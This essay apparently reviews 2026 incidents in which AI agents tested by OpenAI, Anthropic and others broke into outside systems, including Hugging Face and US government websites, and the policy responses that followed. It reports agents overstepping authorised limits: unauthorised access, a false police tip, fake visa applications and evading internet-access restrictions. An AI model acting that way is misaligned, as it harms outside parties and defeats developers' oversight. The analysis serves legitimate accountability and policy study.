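From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and said so publicly the next day. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the case and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

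The attack is a good test of safety by default. It hurt a company that had no part in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI traced it only after the victim had gone public. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so any correction had to come from ordinary incentives or from powers governments already had.

### Who was harmed, and how the cases came to light

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records in July (Moon, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, 2026). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*, 2026). It announced a fourth case in September (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). Meta and Google also disclosed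 breaches during tests.

On October 9 Anthropic published another list of cases, some of them on federal, state and local agency websites. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) describes one in which a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Another model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) quotes an official as saying the department's systems were unharmed. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases on its October list as minimal.

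The model submitted one of those applications in May and the other 19 in August. Anthropic told the State Department about them on October 8, more than four months after the first and between five and ten weeks after the rest. The White House said the company had discovered the cases in late September, so most of that time had passed before Anthropic knew about them.

The delay in Australia is harder to establish. On September 27, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported that the Australian Senate was calling in the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic over a breach of a government system. Its later article, *Trump Announces Formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), mentions reports that OpenAI agents tried to hack government websites in Australia and Canada. Sputnik gives no date for the breach or for any notice to the Australian government, so its account does not show how long the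 breach went unreported.

### The responses, day by day

The table counts days from July 21, when OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Response | What drove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | July 30 | Anthropic discloses three breaches | OpenAI's disclosure |
| 28 | August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Probably its own fear of a repeat |
| 36 | August 26 | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish reports on the attack | Unknown; OpenAI chose to admit the reviewers |
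| 41 | August 31 | Anthropic says it has paused riskier training and outside cyber tests | Probably its own fear of a repeat |
| 59 | September 18 | California's governor speeds up two new laws on AI auditors | State politics; exact motive unknown |
| 66 | September 25 | OpenAI announces a wider pause | New incidents |
| 69 | September 28 | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own test results |
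| 70 | September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Disputed |
| 71 | September 30 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an investigation | Unknown; it began before day 0 |
| 75 | October 4 | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Disputed |
| 80 | October 9 | The Force tells companies to report incidents | Misuse of government systems |
| 105 | November 3 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Voters, partly over AI and data centres |
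| 135 | December 3 | The accord's signatories accept deadlines | The Force |
| 163 | December 31 | Deadline for hiring external auditors | The accord |

OpenAI announced its first pause after 28 days, and the deadline for hiring the auditors, December 31, comes after 163 days. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 17 percent in the first period and about 2.5-fold in the second. Both steps are far quicker than passing a statute, but the auditors will need more time after they are hired to examine anything.

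### Why the developers slowed down

OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its scores on tasks, for the latest models it was preparing to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and developers moved staff to security work.

No customer or court had ordered any of this, and each week of delay gave rivals a chance to get ahead. The most plausible motive is fear of a second attack. Executives may have worried about what the agents would do to other people, or about the damage to the company's reputation and legal position. Outsiders can't tell from a pause which of these worries led to it.

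Customers shaped one part of Anthropic's response. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new product for businesses that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain their data. Businesses might well pay for this product, but it monitors how customers use Claude, and the breaches happened in Anthropic's own tests.

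There is little evidence of pressure from investors. The commentator Michael Parekh, in *AI* (2026), described the market's reaction by late September as a shrug. Anthropic applied on October 26 to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026). American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks, so Anthropic had good reason to find and report old incidents first. It published its list of cases 17 days before it applied. That timing is consistent with such a motive, but no public evidence shows that the filing prompted the list.

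Sabah also reports that, around the time of the filing, another AI system broke into business software that Anthropic used. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion, cut off the access the same day and stopped using the software. One case is weak evidence, but a company that is the victim has a strong reason to look for the intruder and act at once.

Liability and staff may also have influenced companies. None of the responses in the table followed a court ruling, though a company can act out of fear of a future lawsuit. The influence of staff is easier to see. A researcher resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, and Amodei published his essay on slowing down a few days later. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, notes that Amodei also cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason.

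OpenAI's second pause was wider than its first. On September 25 it said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. News agencies disagree about the trigger. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around limits on its internet access on September 20, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had enough additional safeguards, so the company itself would decide when it was ready.

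Three days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. RTTNews' *Trump Announces Task Force To Oversee AI Policy* (2026) also attributes the decision to safety concerns.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model was costly, so it is the best evidence that a developer will give up sales for safety. It is weaker evidence about the motive. Customers such as banks also don't want agents that overstep their instructions, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales as well as third parties. The decision also held back only one model. By November, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index included a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had either resumed training by then or finished most of that model's training before the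 pause.

### What the White House accord requires

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI) promised internal controls and outside audits. They also agreed to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). They made that commitment in direct response to the summer's incidents.

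Trump's motive is unclear, because he repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax. He may have wanted to reassure voters five weeks before an election, since 64 percent of Americans in a September poll reported by AP thought AI was developing too fast. He may also have preferred a voluntary accord to a binding law. The companies had mixed motives, because a common standard limits the pressure to cut safety and can also prevent stricter rules.

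Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted that the accord had no dates and named no auditors when the companies signed it. The dates came on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which carried a White House statement, by December 31 each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then.

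Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing the dates. Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa* reported that the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies keep their promises. Avani Desai, who runs an auditing firm, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord has a giant loophole, and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from strict rules for auditors, but her question is fair when each company chooses its own auditor.

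Two new California laws create a register and a designation for AI auditors. The legislature began work on both before the incidents, but Governor Newsom's order of September 18 moved some of their deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the order also raises the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies and creating a "kill switch" that the government can verify.

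### Federal agencies and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 30, an official at the FTC, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI's July disclosure, so the incidents did not cause it, though they may have given the investigators more to ask about. The FTC's original reason for investigating remains unknown.

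On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is also one of its leaders, so he now helps to promote an industry that his agency is investigating. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that the Force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities, or until early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. It will also review how companies report breaches to the government, but will recommend only changes that existing legal powers allow.

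The Force acted much faster when the government was the victim. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on October 8. The next day the Force declared that AI companies must report and repair security incidents, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The Force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The administration had imposed no such duty in the 80 days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the July attack. Aydogan notes that the Force's statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, so the requirement may have little effect on a company that refuses to comply.

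CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, was struggling. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found that it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its officials had begun to report informally to the White House, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics told AP that politicians might suppress awkward findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

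Parekh, summarising the New York Times, explains that the European Union's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so it did not clearly apply to the attack on Hugging Face. The European Commission's AI safety unit had about 40 people, and officials who discussed tougher rules in September worried about acting alone.

### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two subjects, and many people oppose data centres over electricity prices, the poll doesn't show how many of these voters were worried about rogue AI agents.

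The elections came too late to cause most of the responses in the table, though politicians may have acted with them in mind. So far, the elections have mostly led to plans. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that intends to investigate quickly when AI systems malfunction. Democrats and outside groups have signalled that they want to examine how companies disclose safety incidents. In early December, AP found no consensus on what a federal law should contain.

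### Whether a new model needs government approval

The American government had a large say in the release of frontier models before OpenAI disclosed the attack. After Anthropic revealed its Mythos model's hacking ability in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the industry and others in the White House resisted the idea.

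The executive order that Trump signed on June 2 was voluntary. Its text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
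3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced Anthropic to withdraw both from public access (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

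OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes customers being approved one at a time. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, so the request delayed the model by about 12 days. Later that month, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, cited two people who said officials were choosing which companies received new models early. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

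In practice, the most capable American models now need the government's consent when officials decide to take an interest. Reddy reaches a similar conclusion from the same two cases in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. A developer that has seen a rival lose access to its customers will hesitate to refuse a request. But no licensing law requires this consent. Nobody has published a standard that models must meet, and developers have no set date by which they can expect an answer and no established way to appeal.

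The government finished its voluntary framework in August, but CBS News reported on September 10 that the text had not been released (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, and his think tank often criticises Trump, but his worry that a president could secretly favour friendly companies would apply to a president of either party.

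Lawyers writing for the website Just Security argue in one article that a voluntary scheme can't bind a developer that doesn't want to be bound, and in another that courts would quickly stop any compulsory approval that had no basis in a statute. Export controls fill some of this gap because the Commerce Department used an existing power in a new way, but courts may find that power narrower than it looked in June.

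Washington had gained control over when models reach customers, but approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were still in testing, and under the order the government's 30 days come just before a developer shares a model with partners. Most of the other incidents also happened while developers were training or testing models in-house.

### Did the correction work?

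An optimist can say that this is how safety by default should work. A victim raised the alarm, and the developer traced the cause within days of the announcement. A competitor checked its own records and reported what it found. Both companies slowed parts of their work despite commercial competition, one gave up a release, and outsiders examined the worst case. Federal officials had a signed accord after 70 days, without waiting for a new statute. Rohin Shah had predicted in 2019 that people would learn from small failures before any fatal one.

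Critics reply that all of these steps came after the harm. Carson, who leads an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation, points out that OpenAI's problems had built up from May to July before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also chose whether to allow the outside review, and set its timetable and limits. OpenAI could end its pauses whenever it chose, and the accord's signatories can leave without penalty.

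The critics' best evidence is that incidents continued after the first round of corrections. A Claude model submitted 19 of the false visa applications in August, when Anthropic was already searching its records and had publicly admitted three breaches. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, and 23 days later an agent got around its internet limits. In 1954, Comet airliners likewise returned to service before anyone knew why the first one had broken up. The later incidents were milder than the July attack, so the companies may have fixed part of the problem, but they had not removed its cause.

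The response was also easier because the harm was small and visible. Hugging Face is a well-known technology company that could recognise a break-in and make it public. If agents had entered a small clinic's network and damaged nothing obvious, perhaps nobody would have reported it. The State Department learned of the visa applications from Anthropic. If the agents had shut down a power grid on July 11, a fast response after July 21 would have come too late to help.

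The events so far show that developers and officials can react within weeks when a failure embarrasses them, but not yet that the reaction makes the next failure less likely. Incident counts alone will not show whether it does, because a company that searches harder will find more incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic are examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to Parekh.

The optimists' case would be much stronger if serious incidents fell relative to the number of agents in use, and if developers found most of them before the victims did. It would also help if a developer kept a pause in place until an outside auditor agreed that the cause was gone, especially if the pause outlasted the news coverage. The evidence would support the critics if a company restarted training without such a check and the same kind of breach happened again, or if a serious breach came from a developer outside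 the accord. A large harm that stayed hidden for months would also count heavily in their favor.

The six companies' December 31 deadline for hiring auditors is an early but limited test, because the promise is easy to keep. It matters more whether the auditors can examine unreleased models during training, whether they may publish what they find, and what happens to a company that doesn't hire one.
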